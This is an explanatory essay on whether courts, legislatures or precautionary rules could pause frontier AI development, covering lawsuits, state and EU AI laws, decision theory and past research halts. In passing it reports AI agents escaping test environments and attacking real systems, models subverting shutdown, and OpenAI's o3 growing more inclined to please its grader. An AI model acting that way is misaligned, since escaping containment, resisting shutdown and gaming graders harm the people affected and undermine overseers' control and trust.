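| Expected loss from extinction | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | $0.1 billion loss | $1.1 billion gain |

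Neither set of guesses is better founded than the other, so the calculation can't tell a judge what to do.

Johnson proposes that the judge ask how likely the physicists are to be wrong, instead of trying to assess the physics. The judge would look at how new and unstable the underlying theory is, whether the work may contain ordinary mistakes, whether the group's culture discourages doubt, and whether the assessors have something to gain. The collider's safety case did poorly on these tests. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable machine could make a black hole, but by 2001 theorists thought the collider might. The next reassurance, that any black holes would evaporate, came into question within about a year. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black-hole danger had ties to CERN. Johnson also reports that four physicists who assessed the Long Island machine had called a one-in-5,000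 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable". He thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider.

A judge who asked his questions about frontier AI would find several reasons for concern. The science of alignment is young and changes quickly, and companies do much of the safety testing on models they intend to sell. The culture at AI companies looks somewhat better than CERN's did in his account, since more than a thousand of their employees have publicly warned about where the work is heading.

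The biggest difference is that CERN denied there was any danger, while several heads of AI companies say there is. Their warnings make it much easier to show that the question is serious, but they are still opinions. A judge applying Johnson's test for bias should remember that calling a product dangerously powerful is also a way of advertising it.

Johnson's method helps a judge decide how far to trust a safety assessment, but it can't establish how large the danger is or how large it must be before a court should act. He worries that if judges halted whatever they couldn't understand, frivolous objectors could block any sufficiently complicated research. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* makes that complaint about the collider suit, calling it an attempt at a "judicial veto of valuable research".

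### When a court did order action against a future harm

In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, had brought the case, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. Although much of the harm lay decades away, the Supreme Court treated it as a real and immediate risk because it threatened Dutch residents directly.

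Urgenda had advantages that a claimant against AI developers would lack. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue in the public interest, so standing was not a serious obstacle. The defendant was a state with a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect life. The government accepted the climate science, including the finding that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40%. The judges held it to the bottom of that range. No comparable figure exists for how capable an AI model may safely be.

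Private companies have proved harder to bind. A Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but would not impose a particular percentage.

American courts have dismissed similar suits against the federal government. The Ninth Circuit dismissed one that a group of children had filed in 2015, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids' Climate Change Lawsuit Against Federal Government* (2020). Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths' Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that a newer challenge to President Trump's orders promoting fossil fuels failed in June 2026 because the judges found the injuries too speculative and the remedy beyond a court's constitutional powers.

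### The suit to freeze frontier AI

Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers in the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), they want an order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its most advanced system on the day of filing. The order would also bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own. This is very close to a pause in the strict sense, though only for five developers. No defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

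The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, including ones a company has only proposed. Because they sued in state court, the federal standing rules that defeated Wagner don't apply. California instead requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the plaintiffs have a reasonable chance of establishing standing.

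The next stages are harder. To prove a practice unlawful under this statute, the plaintiffs must show that it breaks some other law. They count recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the unlawful practices, but no statute specifically forbids either. Computer-crime laws may cover the break-ins by AI agents, but they don't forbid the training. Although "unfair" is a looser term, California judges may decline to apply it where they would have to settle complex economic policy. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but objects that the plaintiffs equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines, though nobody can predict their behaviour with certainty either.

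The order would also need to specify how to judge whether one model is more capable than another, because a company that could be punished for contempt is entitled to know what the order prohibits. A new model might be better at programming but worse at biology, or the same model might do more because someone had given it better tools.

Money could be an obstacle too. A private claimant who wins a preliminary injunction in California normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. If a six-month delay would cost a company $10 billion, no charity could post enough. California's attorney general would be a much stronger plaintiff, able to bring the same claim without posting security or proving any loss of money or property.

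### What existing AI laws can block

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to block a release or stop a training run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

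New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure, incident reports and fines.

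The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could lose its European customers and still train its next model in California. The power would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

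### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would restrict AI development itself. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who violated either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that once the pause ended, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

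The pause has a condition for ending it, which many proposals lack. The ban on superintelligence has no such condition, so it is stricter than the conditional prohibition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

Critics object that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. *Reason* magazine made this argument in November 2026 under a headline about criminalising "today's AI". The sponsors' definition of superintelligence supports the objection. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably meet that description in mathematics, programming and many other subjects. If they do, the new agency would supervise their destruction.

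The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The sponsors' summary does not define these, but it would require the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Existing models have at least one of these capabilities, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so a ban on systems with such traits might cover them. Even if the law should reach these models, as supporters could argue, a criminal statute has to make clear what it forbids. A developer facing 20 years in prison shouldn't have to guess whether "a broad range" includes its current product. Congress could fix much of this by limiting the ban to systems that greatly exceed human ability in nearly every cognitive task.

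The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a more indirect measure, which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The moratorium would end only if that legislation expressly ended it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A building site is much easier to inspect than a training run, but companies could still train more capable models in the data centres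 they already have.

### Who could order a pause now

No American official has clear authority to order a general pause today. The president could ask companies to stop, or pressure them through government contracts, but an order would need a basis in a statute or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such a basis, even during the Korean War. The main emergency economic statute concerns foreign threats and transactions involving a foreign interest, so it would be a weak basis for stopping an American company's research in its own data centre.

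The San Francisco court could order a stop to development if the plaintiffs proved that the companies were breaking the law and gave the judge a workable measure of capability. If the court orders anything, it is more likely to require better containment and monitoring. California's legislature could ban frontier training within the state, where several defendants are headquartered, but companies could train elsewhere and Congress could override the state law.

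Congress is best able to impose a pause on American developers. Its power over interstate commerce almost certainly extends to training frontier models, although companies would probably argue that a ban violated their freedom of speech. Congress would need to pass a statute that defined the forbidden work, exempted existing models, put an agency in charge and set the conditions for ending the pause. The president would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto.

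When Congress regulates business, courts generally ask only whether it had a rational basis for acting, and a 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe would probably qualify. Congress therefore would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely, which is the requirement that makes an injunction so hard to win. Legislators would have to decide for themselves how much evidence of danger is enough.

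## Choosing and applying a precautionary rule

Legislators who can act without proving that a catastrophe is likely still need a rule for how much evidence is enough. Many people would recommend the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry", but that name covers several different rules. Some would require a halt to frontier AI development, others would only allow one, and the strictest may forbid both the development and the halt.

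### Several rules under one name

Each version of the principle combines a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. The best known is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, written by scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission meant to apply the principle.

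The law professor Richard Stewart described a stricter "prohibitory" version, which Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets beside three milder ones.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without waiting for certainty |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
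| European Commission | Effects too dangerous for the level of protection society has chosen | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion and open to review |
| Prohibitory | Substantial harm | An uncertain potential to cause it | A ban, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk |

The Rio version permits a halt but doesn't require one. It removes only one excuse for inaction, so a government could still decide that a pause costs too much. The Wingspread version requires some kind of precaution. It could require a halt if developers failed to meet their burden of proof, but it doesn't specify how much proof is enough.

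The European version also permits a halt without requiring one. The European Commission counts doing nothing as a legitimate decision, though it accepts that a total ban is sometimes "the sole possible response". It also wants officials to consider the views of a scientific minority if those scientists are credible, as people who warn of an AI catastrophe could easily be. Only the prohibitory version would clearly require a halt today, because nobody can show that a system more capable than its makers poses no appreciable risk.

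None of these rules binds an American AI company, and the three official texts are about health and the environment. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for extending the principle to AI in international law. It classes human extinction from AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that even such risks could in theory require precautionary regulation. Congress could adopt any of the four versions, so it needs to know which produce sensible results.

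### How a pause could end in catastrophe

Sunstein accepts weak versions such as Rio's, which he considers sensible but close to a truism. He objects that strong versions lead "in no direction at all". Acting against a danger usually creates other dangers, and so does leaving it alone. A rule against every step that might cause serious harm therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

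A pause could end in catastrophe in at least two ways. A less careful developer or an authoritarian government might build the most powerful systems first. Or a disaster might strike that better AI would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used the second possibility to defend going ahead. According to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction, partly because AI might help against the many other threats to humanity.

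Strong versions of the precautionary rule require little evidence, so that they can cover speculative dangers. The next frontier model might cause a catastrophe, and so might a pause. Both dangers are speculative, but both meet that standard, so legislators who applied such a rule evenly would have to forbid both the model and the pause. They would also have to forbid a slowdown, since it carries some of each danger.

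Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they usually consider one danger at a time. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, worry about whatever comes easily to mind, and forget that regulation has side effects. These habits could mislead either side of the AI debate. A campaigner who never considers what Chinese companies would do during a pause makes the same mistake as an executive who talks about China but never about what the company's own models might do.

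Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, concludes that we probably can't use the precautionary principle to decide whether to go on developing AI, because experts disagree widely about both the dangers and the benefits. That is a fair criticism of the strong versions of the principle, but it is too pessimistic about rules that compare the dangers on each side, which several philosophers have tried to formulate.

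A popular defence of the strong versions is that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to do good. On this view, training a dangerous model causes harm, while pausing only forgoes a benefit. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that imposing a regulation is also an act, so officials are responsible for the harm it causes. His reply works against a legislature but has less force against a company, because a board that decides not to train a model doesn't force anyone else to do anything. The moral case for stopping voluntarily is therefore simpler than the case for a law.

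### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. It compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, it would be absurdly timid, since nobody would ever cross a road. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

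1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Frontier AI easily meets the third condition, and it comes close to meeting the first, because informed people's estimates of the probability of a permanent catastrophe range from about 1% to about 20%. Whether it meets the second is more doubtful, because a healthy thirty-year-old might not mind waiting a few years for AI's potential benefits, but someone dying of a disease it might cure would mind very much. A pause would delay most of the benefits without destroying them, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

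The second condition also assumes that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, which a pause may not do. The table below illustrates this with invented scores: 100 for the full benefits of AI arriving soon, 60 for the same benefits arriving late, and −1,000 for a permanent catastrophe. The last column allows for a reckless rival taking the lead during the pause. Catastrophe scores slightly worse there because the careful developers have stopped and have little to fight it with.

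| | Building would go well | Building would go badly | Building would go well, but a rival would exploit a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| **Pause** | 60 | 60 | −1,100 |

We can ignore the last column for now and suppose there is a 1% chance that building would go badly. Expected value multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. Building comes to 99 − 10 = 89 and pausing to 60, so expected value favours building. Maximin favours pausing, because the worst outcome of pausing is 60 and the worst outcome of building is −1,000. With these scores, the two rules disagree only if the chance of disaster is below about 3.6%. Above that, expected value also favours pausing, so someone who puts the risk at 5% doesn't need a precautionary rule to justify a pause.

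If the rival is included, the worst outcome of pausing is −1,100, so maximin favours building, even if the chance of a rival exploiting the pause is one in a billion. If that chance is 1% and the chance that building goes badly is 10%, building has an expected value of −10 and pausing about 48. The two rules disagree again, but now maximin favours building and expected value favours pausing. If both catastrophes were equally bad, as they would be if everyone died in either case, maximin would not favour either option.

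A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smallest worst-case gap between how you do and the best you could have done in the same circumstances. Here it gives the same results as maximin, which are to pause if the last column is left out and to build if it is included.

A better compromise is to give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to do this. In a simple version, the worst outcome might count for 10% of the score and the expected value for 90%. Pausing then wins in both examples above. But if the two catastrophes each had a 1% chance, building would win, with a score of −20 against −66 for pausing. A sensible precautionary rule therefore requires legislators to judge at least which catastrophe is more likely, and by roughly how much.

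Steel instead objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks, nearly any rule would recommend it. A pause in frontier development has large drawbacks and might fail, and Gardiner's conditions give no guidance for cases like that.

### Precautions that pass their own test

Steel's revised rule fits AI better. It lets people adjust the harm, the evidence and the remedy to suit each case, but requires the remedy to be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also forbid it. Steel's example of one that might fail this test is a preventive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, because a war can itself bring disaster. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.

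According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applying a precautionary rule involves first choosing a safety target, then finding the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule no longer forbids its own remedy. For frontier AI, the target might be to avoid a permanent catastrophe. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough evidence, the rule would forbid both building and pausing, so the standard has to be higher.

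A precautionary rule could apply only to actions where people have already observed the main parts of the process that could lead to catastrophe. Building frontier AI plausibly meets that standard. AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems, and OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader as training went on, though nobody has seen an agent capable of taking over the world. But an American pause on its own may also meet the standard, because competitors abroad already exist and have strong reasons to continue, and their systems could go wrong in the same ways. In that case, the rule would also forbid the pause meant to prevent the catastrophe.

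A verified global pause does better than a national one because it removes the danger from rivals. The main remaining risk is a disaster that advanced AI would have prevented. The evidence for that risk is weaker, since it depends on a guess about what systems nobody has built could do. Steel's test therefore supports a global pause more clearly than a national one. Amodei, who would have Anthropic join a global pause but not an American one, has reached much the same position through different reasoning. A pause enforced by threats of war might fail the test for the same reason as the invasion of Iraq.

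Steel's rule also requires efficiency, so it would favour a slowdown or a licensing system over a pause if either met the same safety target while sacrificing less. Advocates of a pause can answer that a slowdown only postpones the dangerous systems and that licensing needs safety tests nobody has yet. These are good answers today, but they would weaken if the tests improved.

The test still leaves room for bias, because somebody has to judge whether two different dangers meet the same standard of evidence. A legislator who already wanted a pause could judge the evidence of danger from AI leniently and the evidence of danger from rivals strictly. It could help to ask people on each side to describe the danger they take less seriously, and to check whether their opponents accept the description.

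Sunstein, too, came to accept a narrow rule for catastrophes. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for terrible outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. It allows regulators to concentrate on preventing the worst case, but requires them to compare the worst cases under the alternatives and count what the precaution would cost. In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped applies to AI, he still counts decisions that combine significant benefits, unknown probabilities and a catastrophic outcome among "the most difficult cases".

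For AI, Sunstein's rule is useful mainly as a checklist. A legislator who followed it would not dismiss the danger because nobody can calculate it, and an advocate would not compare the worst result of building with the average result of pausing. The rule doesn't specify how much extra weight the worst case should get, so two people who followed it carefully could still vote differently.

### Steps that nobody can take back

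A gambler who bets everything he owns again and again will eventually lose it, even at good odds, and then he can't keep playing to win it back. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call such cases problems of ruin. They would forbid an activity suspected of risking severe global harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. They confine the rule to specific kinds of danger so that it doesn't forbid everything.

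The arithmetic of repeated risks supports precaution. If each step carries a probability *p* of ruin and the steps are independent, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Häggström applies this to Aaronson's 2%. If that risk were acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model. After 35 models, the chance of humanity having survived would be about 49%. A regulator who approved models one at a time could find every decision reasonable and still allow an intolerable total risk.

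The risks from different frontier models are correlated, however. If alignment turns out to be easy, most models will be safe for the same reason, and the total risk will be lower than the formula gives. It could also be higher if the danger grows with each generation.

Threats other than AI can also cause ruin. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war, pandemics and other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that safe AI could remove it. A two-year pause would then add about 0.2% to the total risk, while a century without advanced AI would add nearly 10%. The ruin argument therefore supports a temporary pause much better than a permanent ban. Even for a temporary pause, Taleb and colleagues give a clear answer only if the pause itself has no suspected risk of causing ruin. An American pause might carry that risk if it let a reckless rival take the lead.

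Economists describe a related reason for waiting, known as option value. When a step can't be reversed and you expect to learn more about it soon, it can be worth giving up some immediate benefit to keep the choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness.

With the same scores as in the decision table, no rival, and a 10% chance that building would go badly, building now has an expected value of −10. This time a pause reveals whether building would go badly but doesn't reduce the danger. Developers then build only if it is safe, which gives a 90% chance of scoring 60 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 for never building, or 54 on average. If the pause revealed nothing and they built anyway, they would face the same danger later for smaller benefits and the expected value would fall to −46, so the advantage of waiting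 comes entirely from what people learn.

If the important lessons come only from stronger models, as Amodei thinks was true in 2023, a pause preserves the option to decide later but prevents researchers from getting the information that makes that option valuable. The case for a pause is stronger in 2026, because even Amodei thinks researchers could learn a great deal from existing models.

Pausing also has irreversible effects. Patients could die waiting for delayed treatments, and a country that gives up a technological lead may not regain it. Extinction is different in degree, because it would leave nobody to make further choices.

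European and international rules already call for reviewing precautionary measures when the evidence improves. The European Commission would keep a measure in force as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, rather than until a fixed date. A World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments to look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter didn't follow this pattern, because it had a fixed end date. A pause with conditions for ending it would, provided that somebody paid for the research needed to meet them.

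### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If the possible harm is large enough, even a minute probability seems to justify any precaution. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and that counting the 10¹⁶ people who, by one estimate, might live on Earth in future raises the average to ten billion. Some philosophers also count humans who might one day settle other galaxies, and then even a probability of one in 10³⁰ can produce an average of trillions of deaths. Crossing a street is probably more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe.

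Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God. They object that it would let anyone demand a ban on anything by describing a horrible enough outcome. Häggström takes the objection seriously enough that he won't call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden solely because its probability multiplied by the harm is large. He also leaves future generations out of his argument, since an AI that might kill everyone alive today is reason enough to act.

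The usual reply is that precaution applies only to realistic dangers. Hopster writes that doom scenarios "should surpass a minimal level of plausibility", and notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". A danger might pass if many credible experts can describe how it would come about and people have observed parts of that process. The danger of AI catastrophe meets this standard, given the researchers' estimates, the company heads' warnings and the incidents of 2026.

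This requirement rules out fanciful dangers but doesn't help us choose between realistic ones. Steel points out that a precaution may have harmful effects that meet the same threshold. For example, a pause could realistically lead to an authoritarian government building advanced AI first.

Most people who take AI catastrophe seriously don't rely on tiny probabilities. At 1%, the bottom of the range, the same multiplication gives 80 million expected deaths. People insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The comparison with Pascal is a good answer to an advocate who claims that even a one-in-a-billion chance would justify a pause, but not to one who thinks the chance is 5%.

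### Who has to prove what

Häggström asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead has started to rise, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to do when he wrote. He sees three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver: nobody knows the probability of disaster from AI, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

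Häggström is right about the third and probably about the first. The second is less clear, because the benefits are larger too. A passenger might accept a 1% risk if the taxi were rushing a dying relative to hospital. Häggström's conclusion holds only if the catastrophe is bad enough, given its probability, to outweigh the benefits. He believes it is, partly because he puts the present risk well into double digits.

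He concludes that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He cites the first nuclear test as a warning. In 1945 physicists on the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but the report on the question, published the next year, called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that fully characterising such risks would take more research. Neither feared outcome happened, but the nuclear test and the release of GPT-4 both went ahead before the checks were finished.

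One practical reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they know most about their models and can best afford to investigate them. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle partly because it makes companies research the risks they create. If critics have to prove danger, a company may do better not to investigate, and liability law creates a similar incentive.

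Under a precautionary burden of proof, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, supporters of an activity must show that it is safe to a stated standard. That standard needn't be certainty, which answers the usual objection that nobody can prove a negative. European law already imposes this requirement for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must demonstrate the danger, though officials can shift the burden to the producer case by case.

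The standard for medicines would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A drug company can try its product on a few hundred volunteers, while a model capable of causing a global catastrophe would be dangerous even to test. Häggström gives the example of a model that is very good at manipulating people. Someone would need to rule out that ability before letting staff test the model, but could do so only by testing it.

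A requirement to prove safety could therefore amount to an indefinite ban, unless the legislature set a standard that somebody could eventually meet. The standard should limit the combined risk from all models. To keep the total risk from fifty models below 1%, the risk from each would have to be below about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. No existing test comes close to demonstrating a risk that low for a model more capable than its makers.

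Dividing the burden of proof is probably fairest. Advocates of restriction would first have to show a realistic route to serious and irreversible harm, which they have done. Developers would then have to show that the risk from their next model is below the legislature's limit, which none of them can do yet. Finally, because a pause is also risky, its advocates would have to show that it is less likely than continued development to end in catastrophe. They can make that case fairly well for a pause that every leading country joins. For a pause that only American companies observe, they would also have to show that rivals wouldn't build the same systems with less care.

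Häggström doubts that evidence alone can settle whether development should proceed, because developers would also need permission from the people they put at risk. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment, but if all eight billion people could veto frontier AI, or any large engineering project, hardly any would go ahead. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. By the same standard, a legislature that imposed a pause would also need the public's consent, since some people would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found.

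## Comparing AI with technologies that were halted before

Advocates of an AI pause often cite the geneticists who stopped their own experiments in 1974, while opponents cite the nuclear shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident. Both are precedents for acting on a precautionary rule. Their usefulness to a legislator depends on how closely the halted technologies resemble frontier AI, and on whether the successful halts had some advantage that an AI pause would lack.

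### Scientists who stopped their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning research that could have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts how another biologist telephoned Berg to object and Berg postponed that part of the work. Within two years, researchers had an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different species.

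In July 1974 Berg and a small group of leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strains lacked. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The new methods hadn't hurt anyone, and most other genetic research carried on.

The recombinant DNA halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. They had no test that could show the experiments were safe, so they matched the precautions to their best guesses about the danger. Guidelines issued in 1976 required airlocks and showers for the most hazardous permitted work. Some experiments had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million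 would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Officials did not begin to substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, after experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the original fears "greatly overstated" and the episode a success, because the research went on to produce human insulin, vaccines and much else.

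Asilomar is the best evidence that people can end a halt without first proving safety. AI developers would find it harder to copy because AI agents, unlike weakened bacteria, can look for ways out of containment, and some have already got out of their test environments. The biologists also had little to lose because they had no products to sell, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium was "universally observed", but nobody was inspecting laboratories. In 1977, during the race to clone the insulin gene, a team in San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH hadn't yet certified.

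Fredrickson, who directed NIH in those years, also describes a problem that any AI pause would share. The scientists at Asilomar didn't know enough to judge the hazards, and they had put off the experiments that would have let them do so.

A more recent appeal asks scientists to stop before the technology exists. The molecules of life have a handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built entirely from their mirror-image versions. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that immune systems might not recognise such an organism and that natural predators might not be able to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group, which included several scientists who had been working towards mirror life, thought that nobody could make one for at least a decade and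 asked that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

In July 2026 the US government adopted part of this. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, in a category of research that federal agencies may no longer fund. It acknowledges in another footnote that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

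The appeal not to create mirror bacteria is the closest precedent in principle to an AI pause. It came before any accident, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But no company earns money from mirror bacteria, and chemists can pursue most of the likely benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs, by making mirror molecules without a living cell. It is also too early to say whether researchers will still hold back once they can build mirror bacteria.

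### Withholding public money

In 2014 two American government laboratories had accidents, one with anthrax and the other with bird flu. That October the government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The halt lasted three years and two months, until officials had written a procedure for reviewing such proposals, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains. Restarting therefore required a new committee process, not evidence that the work had become safer.

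The pause was also incomplete. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects but that officials later exempted 10 of them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, wanted the pause extended to privately funded experiments, which it had never covered.

The committee that replaced it had reviewed only four projects by 2024, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office. It accepted two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. Those rejections suggest that the review was more than a formality, but four cases in about six years could mean either that few scientists proposed such work or that officials seldom referred it for review.

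President Trump ordered a second halt in May 2025. The order immediately suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Officials took nearly fifteen months, and the new policy replaced the suspension with a standing ban on funding the most dangerous work. Doubtful cases go to an independent review body.

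Meanwhile, the definition included a good deal of ordinary medical research. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and the Treatment Action Group (2025) counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year. Many of these studies investigated how the bacterium already resists drugs, and some aimed to weaken it. The group campaigns for tuberculosis research and is hardly neutral, but it cites a *Washington Post* report that a senior NIH official had added nearly a dozen studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar worries about the final policy.

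Congress couldn't halt frontier AI training by withholding grants, because private investors pay for it. A pause on AI would also face the same problem with definitions. Biologists and officials can't agree on which experiments make a germ more dangerous, and a rule against making AI "more capable" would probably restrict some harmless work and allow some harmful work.

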